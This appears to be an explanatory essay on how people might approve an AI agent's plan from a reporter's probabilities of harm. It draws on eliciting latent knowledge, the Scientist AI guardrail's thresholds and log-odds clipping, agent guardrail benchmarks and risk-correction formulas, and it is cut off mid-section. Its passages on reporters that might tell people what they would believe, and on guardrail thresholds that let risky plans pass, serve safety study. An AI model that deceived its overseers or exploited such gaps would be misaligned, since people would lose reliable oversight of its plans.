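# Deciding whether to approve an AI's plan from its reported probabilities of harm

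## The decision that remains when an AI reports risks truthfully

AI agents work out a series of steps toward a goal and then take them. As agents get more capable, their plans get longer and more technical, and people find it harder to tell what a plan will do by reading it. In one approach from AI safety research, one system proposes a plan and a *reporter*, which may be a separate AI or part of the same one, states how likely the plan is to cause various harms. Then a person, or a rule that people wrote in advance, determines whether the plan is approved.

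Most of the technical difficulty lies in making the reporter truthful about things that people cannot easily check. Suppose researchers solve that problem, and the reporter truthfully gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that a plan will cause a famine. Someone still has to decide whether that chance is low enough. The answer depends on the plan's benefits, what would happen without it, and how much extra weight, if any, a famine deserves for being a famine. An *approval rule* settles these matters in advance by specifying how probabilities and stakes determine whether a plan is approved or refused. There are several respectable approval rules, and they can lead to different decisions about the same plan.

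### What a truthful reporter would be

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the reporter problem its usual form. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report the information it has, including information missing from the data people can see. In the paper's example, an AI runs the machinery of a vault that protects a diamond. It predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. But a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can also produce a good-looking video. The model must represent the swap internally to predict the video correctly. The aim is to train the model so that people can ask whether the diamond is still there and get an answer based on that internal representation.

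In this design the reporter is a second output attached to the predicting model, and it shares much of that model's computation. The obvious way to train it is with questions that people can answer confidently themselves, in the hope that it will keep answering honestly when the questions get harder. Christiano and colleagues explain why it might not. A reporter could translate the model's internal representation into human terms, as intended, or it could work out what a person watching the video would believe and give that as its answer. Either method would answer all the training questions correctly. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, which is when a reporter is needed.

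Even a complete solution would not settle whether to approve a plan. The version of the problem that Christiano and colleagues mainly want to solve, which they call narrow, covers questions whose answer would be unambiguous to somebody who understood what was going on, such as whether the diamond is in the room. They place "How good are the consequences of action A?" far outside the narrow problem. They also leave aside the complexity of human values and the choice of a decision theory.

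An appendix to Christiano and colleagues' report sketches how truthful answers might still guide action. A person uses the answers to judge which possible version of themselves, a day from now, they would most trust to take over the decision. That later self does the same, and so on until the decision reaches people wise enough to judge the distant future. In a world without chance, each choice of successor could rest on plain facts. In the real world, each person must choose among probability distributions over successors, and Christiano and colleagues grant that combining these is not straightforward, though they think it can be done. Anyone deciding whether to approve an AI's plan faces the same problem on a smaller scale. They have to weigh a small chance of a bad outcome against a large chance of a good one, and a truthful report of the risks doesn't tell them what weights to use.

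### A guardrail with the number left blank

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed what is probably the clearest design for acting on reported probabilities. They call it Scientist AI because its job is to explain the world rather than act in it. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data. An inference machine then combines those theories, weighted by how well the evidence supports them, to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. The design gives the system no goals of its own, but the system can serve as a *guardrail* for an AI that does have goals, checking that AI's outputs before they affect the world.

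The check starts with the safety rule that people have given the system. Such rules are vague, so the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one plausible reading of the rule. If that probability is above a threshold, the guardrail rejects the action, and a simpler system with narrower powers or a human may take over.

Whether a plan is approved depends on the threshold for acceptable risk, which Bengio and colleagues do not fix. They write of a "predefined" or "specified" threshold, and of allowing an action or not according to "our risk tolerances". They advise using a more conservative threshold when the estimate comes with a margin of uncertainty, which is sensible, but the designer still has to choose the threshold to adjust. It would be odd for the design to contain the number, because the same guardrail could oversee an assistant that books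 flights or one that runs a reservoir, and nothing in its architecture distinguishes the two.

As described, the comparison also covers only harm, not benefits. A fixed upper limit like this is a *probability cap*, and it is the same for an action that would save a city as for one that would save somebody ten minutes. The guardrail has a second trigger, which raises a warning if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. The two triggers can give different results. For example, a one-in-a-billion catastrophe falls below almost any threshold people would set, but a careful person might still call it plausible.

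*Introducing LawZero*, Bengio's announcement of the non-profit he set up to pursue this research, describes the guardrail as rejecting an agent's proposed action if it is likely to cause harm. In ordinary speech, "likely" means something like "more often than not". Hardly anyone would accept that standard for a plan that might cause a famine, so "likely" here stands for a probability threshold.

The current version of the design openly leaves the same gap. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call a predictor honest if it is calibrated (events to which it gives 10% happen about 10% of the time) and non-strategic (it never slants an answer for the sake of the answer's effects). An honest predictor can still be wrong because it lacks data or computing power. They argue that people should decide which event counts as the harm. The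 designer also sets how much added risk is acceptable over a whole deployment, measured in log-odds relative to a system that gives no answers. A stricter limit leaves less residual risk but makes more predictors count as dangerous, a trade-off they describe without trying to resolve. They also concede that the design only partly meets the challenge of eliciting latent knowledge. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen, Malkin and colleagues (2025) derive a more cautious figure, a bound on the probability of harm that accounts for every theory still plausible, but using that bound to approve or reject a plan still requires a cut-off.

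### Guardrails that return a verdict

Most guardrails for current agents don't estimate the probability of harm. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a monitor checks the agent's past actions and its proposed next action, then returns "allow" or "block". After a block, the agent stops or plans again. Some systems score inputs against a fixed list of kinds of harm, but these scores are not probabilities that a particular harm will happen.

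*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guardrails for agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. The guardrail receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the agent's next action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, and the unsafe shortcut also deletes other browsing history. The best of four guardrails, built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 79.9% right on 324 actions that people had labelled.

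They then ran an agent on 45 tasks with built-in hazards. On its own, it completed 62.2% safely and 37.8% unsafely. With the best guardrail, unsafe completions fell to 33.3%, a difference of two tasks, and safe completions stayed at 62.2%. The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and halted another, but it also halted a safe run.

Stronger models have come out since, so those accuracy figures are probably out of date. A more lasting problem is that the answer is a label, which depends on a threshold nobody can see. The people who labelled the test actions used a definition that counts an action as unsafe if it would cause or "materially enable" a consequential side effect, and they had to judge for themselves how much enabling was material.

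The guardrails also seem to have used different thresholds. Two of them ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. One, which Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan prompted themselves, caught 48% of the unsafe actions. The other, an existing system called DeAction, caught only 21%, but was right slightly more often when it flagged an action (82% of the time against 77%). These results roughly fit the explanation that DeAction needed stronger evidence to flag an action, but it may also just have been worse at detecting unsafe ones. If both had returned probabilities, a reader could have begun to tell these explanations apart, and could have changed the threshold. When a guardrail returns only a verdict, whoever wrote its instructions has already set the threshold, perhaps without noticing. That may be tolerable when a browsing history is at stake, but if a plan could starve a region, people will want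 to see the probability and choose the threshold themselves.

### Expected value and an invented plan

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Very small probabilities are easier to write as powers of ten. For example, 10⁻⁴ is 1 in 10,000 and 10⁻⁹ is 1 in a billion. Each decrease of 1 in the exponent means the event is ten times less likely.

The *expected value* of a plan is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A plan with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 5,000 people, and no other effect, has an expected loss of 5 lives. Carrying out the plan once would kill either 5,000 people or no one, but the average loss over a great many such plans would be about 5 lives. Much of the disagreement about which approval rule to use is about whether that average is the right guide to a choice that people make once.

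The following plan and its numbers are invented. An AI proposes a ten-year programme of weather modification over a river basin where 10 million people live. People must approve or refuse the whole programme. The table measures each of three possible outcomes in lives, compared with the *refusal baseline*, which is what people expect to happen, including any harm, if they refuse.

| Outcome | Reported probability | Lives, relative to refusal |
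|---|---|---|
| All goes well | 0.999899999 (the remainder) | 200 saved |
| Famine | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | 100,000 lost |
| Global collapse | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | 8 billion lost |

The losses are net of anyone the programme saves before things go wrong. A *reported probability* is the reporter's figure before anyone corrects it for the chance that the analysis behind it is mistaken. Because the reporter here is truthful, these are its real estimates, but they could still be wrong.

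The numbers were chosen to make the decision hard. The programme will almost certainly save 200 people, about 20 a year out of 10 million, and nobody will ever be able to identify them. The famine would kill as many people as 1% of the basin's population. The collapse would kill nearly everyone on Earth, and nearly all of those people live outside the basin and would gain nothing from better weather there. The collapse is 100,000 times less likely than the famine but 80,000 times worse, so the two harms are about equally serious if we multiply probability by severity, but not if we consider either one alone.

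Approval rules for a plan like this fall into three groups. An *expected-value rule* permits the programme if its average result is better than that of refusing it. A *risk-averse rule* gives the famine and the collapse more weight than their probabilities alone would. A *precautionary rule* forbids the programme because a harm that grave is plausible, even if its probability is very low or unknown.

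## Stating the harm, the period and the alternative

All of these approval rules take a probability as input, but "a 1 in 10,000 chance of famine" is too vague to use. It doesn't specify what counts as a famine, the period, the population, or the alternative used for comparison. Two people could accept the figure, apply the same rule and still disagree about the plan because they have different events in mind.

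People can misunderstand even a rain forecast. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. Meteorologists mean that it rains the next day in 3 out of 10 cases when conditions are like today's. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose that meaning, but the most common answer in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens was that it would rain for 30% of the time. Gigerenzer and colleagues also describe a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that 3 to 5 in every 10 patients would have a problem, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

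People could misread the famine figure in the same way. Someone who took 1 in 10,000 as the share of residents who will starve would think the weather programme was certain to kill 1,000 people. Someone who took it as a yearly chance would put the chance over the whole ten years at about 1 in 1,000, ten times the reporter's figure.

### The event, the period and the people exposed

A *harm event* is a precisely stated bad outcome that either happens or does not happen within a stated time. For the weather programme, "famine" can mean "hunger kills 100,000 people in the basin within ten years of the start".

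The exact wording can change which event a probability describes. In January 2026 US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in a raid that killed 75 people. Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, ruled that this was not an invasion. Quartz reported that its contract covered only an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", so the odds did not give the chance of American troops landing there.

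The period matters just as much. A 1 in 10,000 chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1 in 100,000 a year. But if all the risk falls in the first year, when nobody yet knows how the rains will respond, the yearly average understates that year's risk tenfold. A ten-year period also leaves out a famine in year eleven, which is a serious omission if the danger comes from stopping the programme.

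The average basin resident's chance of dying in the famine is the probability that the plan causes it, multiplied by the share of residents it would kill. That share is 1%, so the average resident's chance is 1 in a million.

| | Famine | Global collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over the whole programme | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Chance per year, if evenly spread | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 10 billion |
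| A basin resident's chance of dying, over ten years | 1 in a million | about 1 in a billion |
| A basin resident's chance of dying, per year | about 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 10 billion |
| Average number of deaths, over ten years | 10 | 8 |

The choice of unit changes which harm looks worse. A basin resident is about 1,000 times more likely to die in the famine than in the collapse, yet the average death tolls are nearly equal because the collapse exposes 800 times as many people. A limit on each resident's risk would therefore take almost no account of the collapse. Averages can also mislead within the basin. If all the famine deaths fell on the poorest tenth of residents, their risk would be 1 in 100,000 and everyone else's would be zero. Regulators state limits in their own units, such as per year of operation or per hour of flight, so anyone who borrows a limit has to convert the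 plan's figures first.

### Why one number is too few

The bottom row of the table adds up to 18 deaths on average. A programme certain to kill exactly 18 people would have the same average, but hardly anyone would call the two equally risky. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to defining risk as probability times consequence. They preferred "probability and consequence", and defined a risk as the full list of what can happen, with the probability and damage of each possibility.

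They then turn the list into a curve by ranking the outcomes by severity and adding up the probabilities, starting from the worst. For any number of deaths, the curve gives the chance of at least that many. For the weather programme, the chance of at least 100,000 deaths is 1 in 10,000 plus 1 in a billion. Just above 100,000 it drops to 1 in a billion, and it stays there up to 8 billion. For the programme that kills exactly 18 people, the chance is 100% up to 18 deaths and zero after that.

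The curve also shows that the reporter's figures, taken literally, give a disaster that kills at least a million people the same probability as one that kills nearly everybody. That can't be right for a real river basin. Kaplan and Garrick point out that each entry on such a list is a category covering many versions of an accident with slightly different damage, so the steps approximate a smooth curve. A person deciding on the programme could ask the reporter for the chance of at least 1,000 deaths, at least a million, and so on, and would learn much more from the answers than from the word "famine".

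The curves for two designs can cross. One design may be more likely to kill a few people and the other more likely to kill thousands, so neither is simply riskier. To rank them, somebody has to decide how much weight to give each level of damage. Kaplan and Garrick warn that reducing a curve to one number this way loses a great deal of information. But approval is a yes-or-no decision, so the curve has to be reduced at some point. It is better for people to do this in the approval rule, where they can argue about it, than for the reporter to do it before anyone sees the curve.

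### Compared with what

Kaplan and Garrick also argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person accepts a risk only for the benefits that come with it. They agree with critics of nuclear power that no analysis of reactors could list every possible accident. But they reply that any alternative to building reactors, including doing nothing, also needs an analysis, which would be incomplete in the same way.

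In Britain in 1995, a warning that left out the alternative did a lot of damage. Officials announced that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots, and many women stopped taking them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Just a Numbers Game*, an estimated 13,000 additional abortions followed in England and Wales within a year. The risk had doubled from 1 woman in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. The warning gave the relative increase without the absolute one, and it didn't compare the risk of clots with what would happen to women who gave up the pill.

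A later warning about clots, from AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine, was handled much better. *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), from Cambridge's Winton Centre, compared the serious harms the vaccine would cause with the intensive-care admissions it would prevent. For every 100,000 people in their twenties, the vaccine would cause about 1.1 serious harms. At a low rate of infection, roughly that of the UK in March 2021, it would prevent 0.8 admissions every 16 weeks, slightly fewer than the harms. At a medium rate it would prevent 2.2, twice the number of harms. The vaccine's own risk was the same in both cases, but going without it was more dangerous when the infection rate was higher.

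Changing the period could also reverse the comparison. The Winton Centre notes that the benefits build up every day a vaccinated person is exposed to the virus. If infections had stayed low for 32 weeks instead of 16, the number of admissions prevented would have doubled to 1.6 and exceeded the harms. Regulators made the same kind of comparison. The European Medicines Agency's *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine* explains that the agency's committee worked out how many hospital admissions and deaths the vaccine would prevent at high, medium and low infection rates.

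### A guardrail that measures added risk

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues build a refusal baseline into the guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, its predictor estimates two probabilities of the harm event, one if the answer is released and one if it is withheld, and the guardrail compares them. A similar comparison, between approving and refusing, could govern an agent's plan.

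Both are causal estimates of what would happen if somebody set the output one way or the other and changed nothing else. This matters for plans too, because a reporter that treated a refusal as evidence might infer that officials had found a flaw in the plan. Its estimate would then reflect that inference as well as the effects of refusing.

The guardrail makes its comparison in *log-odds*. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. If p₁ is the probability of harm with the output and p₀ the probability without it, the added log-odds are:

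ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

The system withholds an output when this difference reaches a threshold. This threshold is separate from the limit on a whole deployment. Suppose the designer sets it at ln 2, about 0.69, which means the odds have doubled.

| Chance of harm without the output | Chance with it | Odds multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 1.98 | passes |
| 1 in 7,000 | 2 in 7,000 | just over 2 | blocked |
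| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 1,000 | blocked |

If the harm is a famine that kills 100,000 people, the output that passes the guardrail adds 8,000 deaths on average, while the blocked output in the bottom row adds 0.0001.

There is a case for measuring harm this way, because the main danger the paper considers is a predictor that has gone wrong and reliably brings about something that would otherwise almost never happen. A thousandfold jump in the odds is a good sign of that, even when the resulting probability is tiny. But approving plans is a different job. When probabilities are small, they are nearly the same as odds, so the guardrail in effect measures relative risk. It would have responded to the contraceptive pill, shown in the middle row, much as the British public did.

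If a harm cannot happen without the plan, p₀ is zero and its log-odds are minus infinity, so any plan that makes the harm possible adds an infinite amount. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by *clipping* the probabilities. They choose a small constant ε, then raise any probability below ε to ε and lower any probability above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. With ε at one in a million, a trillionth and a billionth both become a millionth, so the difference between them disappears and the output in the bottom row now passes.

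If refusing the weather programme leaves no chance of either harm, and the threshold stays at a doubling, ε determines whether the programme is approved.

| ε | Famine (1 in 10,000) | Collapse (1 in a billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | passes | passes |
| 1 in a million | blocked | passes |
| 1 in a trillion | blocked | blocked |

When the baseline is zero, this guardrail is effectively a probability cap, because it blocks a plan once a harm's probability reaches about twice ε. The paper introduces ε to keep the log-odds finite and requires only that it lie between 0 and 1/2. An engineer could easily choose ε for numerical convenience and unintentionally decide whether the guardrail blocks a plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of collapse.

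The table also has a separate test for each harm. If the designer had defined a single event, "famine or collapse", the collapse would have contributed one part in 100,000 of that event's probability, and no choice of ε would have revealed the risk of collapse.

### When refusing carries a risk of its own

Bengio and colleagues note that their measure assumes that withholding an output is the cautious choice and that nothing further happens by default. They write that the threshold needs separate analysis where abstaining is itself risky, and that a system that takes actions needs a conservative default.

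Suppose instead that drought already threatens the basin, so that refusing the programme leaves a 3 in 10,000 chance of a famine of the same size. The programme would end the drought risk but carry its own 1 in 10,000 chance of famine. Approval cuts the chance of famine by two-thirds, so the guardrail rightly allows it as far as famine is concerned. A cap of 1 in 100,000 on the probability of famine, applied without a baseline, would block the programme, resulting in an average of 30 famine deaths instead of 10.

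The guardrail does worse if the programme does nothing about the drought. The programme then raises the chance of famine from 3 to about 4 in 10,000, and it passes because the odds go up by only a third. Yet in a basin with no drought, with ε at one in a million, the guardrail blocked a programme that added the same 1 in 10,000. The programme causes 10 deaths on average in either basin, and it is hard to see why people already at risk should get less protection from a new danger.

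A plan can also reduce one harm while increasing another. If ε is set at one in a trillion, the guardrail blocks the version of the programme that ends the drought because of the risk of collapse, however much famine the programme would prevent, since a fall in one harm cannot offset a rise in another. Precautionary rules have much the same problem when acting and not acting both carry grave risks. *AI Safety* (2026), a later account of the Scientist AI guardrail, describes it as estimating benefits as well as harms and uncertainty, then comparing them with preset thresholds. This would at least count the prevented famine, but somebody would still have to decide how much prevented famine justifies a one-in-a-billion chance of collapse.

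The refusal baseline should also describe what people would actually do after saying no. People who turn down weather modification may build grain stores instead. If the stores cut the probability of a drought famine to 1 in 20,000, the programme's 1 in 10,000 is twice the risk of refusing, and the guardrail blocks it. Kaplan and Garrick would agree if the stores brought the same benefits, because they consider a risk unacceptable when people can get the same benefit another way with less risk.

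### Who defines the harm

Bengio and colleagues let people choose the harm event and state it in ordinary language, but acknowledge that this is hard. They say that a definition able to withstand a powerful system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough here because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis of the system.

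In their design, the designer specifies which event counts as the harm. For a plan like the weather programme, this gives one party a lot of power over people who may never hear of the plan. If the basin's government counted only deaths in the basin, the expected deaths from the collapse would fall from 8 to 0.01. A small change of wording can have as large an effect. The event "the programme causes a famine" has zero probability if people refuse the programme, so the comparison leaves out the drought unless the event is reworded as "a famine happens in the basin".

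Any description of a harm will leave some vagueness. An honest predictor, as Bengio and colleagues define it, spreads its probability over the plausible readings of a phrase, so a reading that makes harm more likely raises the estimate by an amount that depends on the weight it gets. Suppose the predictor gives 90% weight to reading "famine" as 100,000 deaths from hunger, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and 10% to reading it as any season of food rationing, which has a 5% chance. The combined estimate is about 0.5%, which is fifty times too high if people meant mass death and ten times too low if they meant rationing.

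The second trigger in Bengio and colleagues' earlier guardrail avoids the understatement because a single reasonable reading that points to harm activates it. This also lets one far-fetched but defensible reading delay a good plan. For a plan this large, people would do better to ask the reporter for a separate probability under each reading, and then say which reading they meant.

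## Testing and correcting a very small reported probability

The reporter's answer can be badly wrong even when people have settled exactly which harm they mean. For the weather programme, the reporter puts the chance of global collapse at 1 in a billion, but the chance that the analysis behind that figure contains an unnoticed mistake is surely much greater.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from this. A risk analysis gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the analysis is sound. Call that figure q. Let f be the chance that the analysis is flawed, and h the probability of the disaster if it is. The disaster must happen either with a sound analysis or with a flawed one, so its overall probability is:

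q × (1 − f) + h × f

This is the *corrected probability*. In their example, the reported chance of a catastrophe is 1 in a billion, and f and h are each 1 in 1,000. The first term is just under 1 in a billion and the second is 1 in a million, so the corrected probability is about a thousand times the reported one. If the catastrophe did happen, it would be far more likely that the report was mistaken than that it was correct.

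A reported probability of 1 in a billion can be too high by at most 1 in a billion, and nearly any value of h will be higher, so correcting for a hidden mistake will almost always raise the figure. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary probabilities a mistake could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than reported, but the correction hardly matters in those cases.

Safety engineers use the same formula. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a new system whose makers claim a failure probability of at most 1 in a billion per use. If an assessor is 99% confident in that claim, and sure that the true figure is no worse than 1 in 1,000, the assessor can conclude only that the risk is below about 1 in 100,000. Lowering the makers' claim to 1 in a trillion would leave this bound almost unchanged, because nearly all of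 it comes from the 1% doubt.

### How often careful analyses are wrong

Ord and colleagues split an analysis into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. Each has failed in serious work. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because the physics of his day did not include radioactive heating. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

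Error rates are harder to find. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but by one statistical estimate they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues conclude that f is probably above 1 in 1,000 for many arguments, and that 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a slip in each simple calculation.

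None of these figures measures f, which is how often a risk analysis has a flaw serious enough to undermine its conclusion. Most rounding errors aren't that serious, but a paper can be seriously wrong for decades without being retracted. Given this evidence, 1 in 1,000 is a defensible value for f, while 1 in a million is very hard to defend.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders, which some critics feared could destroy the Earth. For example, they worried that a collision would create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. A safety analysis for an earlier American collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, put the chance of a dangerous strangelet below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis relied on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions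 throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars.

That argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. The safety case did have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out after the collider had been running for five years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. After correcting for this, they put the risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion per year. Experts can miss an important flaw for years, but correcting it does not always reveal a larger danger.

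The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, was that it would create a black hole that would consume the planet. Physicists published no probability for this, although *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, co-author of the main black-hole analysis, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Ord and colleagues instead started from a level of risk that society might accept and calculated what it would require. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept an average of at most 1,000 deaths for running the machine, then f × h, the chance that the safety argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, has to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If f is 1 in 10,000, which they considered generous, h has to be below 0.15%. They thought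 nobody had given a substantive argument for a number that low.

The black-hole analysis was better protected than this suggests, as Ord and colleagues note with approval. Its first argument was that any black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown that they were harmless. If both arguments failed, fast-growing black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. This last argument is partly about h, since it covers what would happen if the accepted physics of black holes were wrong. A defender of the collider could use it to lower either h or f, but not both.

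### Correcting the collapse figure

For the weather programme, suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reporter's analysis of the collapse is flawed. The table shows two values for the chance of collapse if the analysis is flawed.

| Chance of collapse if the analysis is flawed | Corrected probability | Average number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No correction made | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1.1 in 100 million | 88 |
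| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million | about 810 |

The programme is expected to save 200 lives, so the choice between the last two rows matters a great deal. The correction affects the famine figure much less. Even if a flawed analysis meant a 1% chance of famine, the probability would rise only from 1 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 10,000. After the correction, the collapse is by far the more serious of the two harms, which had looked about equally serious before.

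The correction also limits how far a lower reported probability can reduce the corrected figure. With f at 1 in 1,000 and h at 1 in 10,000, the corrected figure cannot fall below 1 in 10 million, whether the reported probability is a billionth, a trillionth or 10⁻⁴⁰.

### The guess inside the correction

One objection is that h is made up. In the bottom row of the table, 99% of the corrected probability comes from multiplying two guesses, and only 1% from the reporter's analysis. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give h. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly say that learning that a mathematical proof of software's correctness is wrong would not tell you whether the software fails often or hardly ever.

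But leaving the correction out is also a guess, because anyone who takes 1 in a billion at face value is assuming that f × h is negligible. For the reported figure to be right to within a factor of two, f × h can be at most about 1 in a billion. If f is 1 in 1,000, the chance of collapse under a flawed analysis must be at most 1 in a million, and somebody should have to justify that assumption.

Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take reports at face value. In their example, that means giving 90% weight to 1 in a billion and 10% to 1 in a million. The average is about 1 in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

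A more worrying objection is that the formula could forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so a critic could always block even that by choosing a large enough value of h. Ord and colleagues reply that when an action has no plausible way of causing the disaster, not acting seems just as likely to cause it, and the two chances cancel. So the refusal baseline needs correcting too. If a flaw in the reporter's understanding of the climate would mean a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapse with or without the weather programme, that flaw gives no reason to refuse. Only the risk that the programme adds should count towards h, and a critic who proposes a high value should have to describe how the programme could cause a collapse.

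### Reporters that average over their own errors

A sufficiently good reporter might already have made this correction. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose averages over competing explanations, and the ideal version of that average is called the *Bayesian posterior*. If the average includes explanations in which the main analysis of the weather programme is wrong, the reported 1 in a billion already includes f × h, and adding f × h again would count it twice.

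That would be a good reason to use a smaller f, but not to set it to zero. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even the ideal posterior can be mistaken if its starting assumptions are bad or the truth lies outside what the model can represent. An average cannot include an explanation that the model cannot express. Their safety argument is relative to this posterior rather than to the truth, so it does not cover a hazard that the posterior misses.

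Limited computing power makes the reported probability less reliable, because in its slower mode of reasoning the predictor averages over only a small set of explanations that another component proposes. Suppose the set consists of 100 explanations drawn at random in proportion to their plausibility, and the only explanation on which the programme is dangerous has a weight of 1 in 1,000. About 90% of the time, the set will not include that explanation, and the reported probability will not reflect the danger at all.

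People can check whether a reporter has allowed for its own mistakes by asking it for f and h as well as the total. The total can never be lower than f × h, so a reporter that gives 1 in 1,000 for f and 1 in 10,000 for h cannot consistently give 1 in a billion for the collapse. If its numbers are consistent, people at least learn how low a value of h the total depends on, and can ask for the reasons behind it.

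### What testing can show

It would be much better to measure these probabilities than to argue about them. Suppose a system gets through n independent trials without failing, and its true probability of failure in each trial is p. The chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the record rules out any p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

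p ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, a thousand trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 3 in 1,000. Supporting a rate below 1 in a billion takes 3 billion trials without a failure, but people will run the weather programme only once.

Engineers met this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy under continuous test would take about 1.14 million years, on average, to fail. With 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

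They also looked at whether testers could save time by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. At that pace, testers would have to fix 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough for the flight. But the remaining bugs cause failures less and less often, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

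Littlewood and Strigini start with an observer who has no prior opinion about a system's reliability. After t hours without a failure, this observer should give the system a t/(t + s) chance of surviving another s hours. The system therefore has to run for a billion hours without a failure before the observer can give it even a 50% chance of surviving a billion more. An observer who starts out very confident in the system needs less testing, but most of the final confidence then comes from the starting belief, which needs its own justification.

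Simulation can reduce this problem. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles only one input a day, and testers can run ten a second, the required test falls from over a million years to 1.32 years. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They added that the uncertainty then lies in the test equipment and in whatever decides which results count as correct. For example, if a simulated river basin leaves out the mechanism behind a collapse, the weather programme would pass 3 billion tests in a row even if it could cause that collapse in the real basin.

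Testing can help estimate f, though. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) ask how far to trust a method of building software that has succeeded all n times it was used. If we start out knowing nothing about the method's reliability, the chance that it fails next time is 1/(n + 2). By the same reasoning, if reviewers had checked 50 of the reporter's past analyses and found no serious flaw, the chance of one in the next would be about 2%. It takes 998 clean checks to bring that down to 1 in 1,000, so the value of f in the table above is optimistic for any new reporter. With f at 2% and h at 1 in 10,000, the corrected probability of collapse would be 2 in a million. The reviewers would also have to examine the reasoning itself, since nearly every analysis that gives a disaster a low probability will seem right because the disaster didn't happen.

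### Calibration where events are rare

The same problem affects tests of calibration. Suppose a reporter makes 1,000 independent forecasts of 1 in a million, but the events are a hundred times as likely, at 1 in 10,000. There is still a 90% chance that none of them happens, in which case the forecasts will look calibrated.

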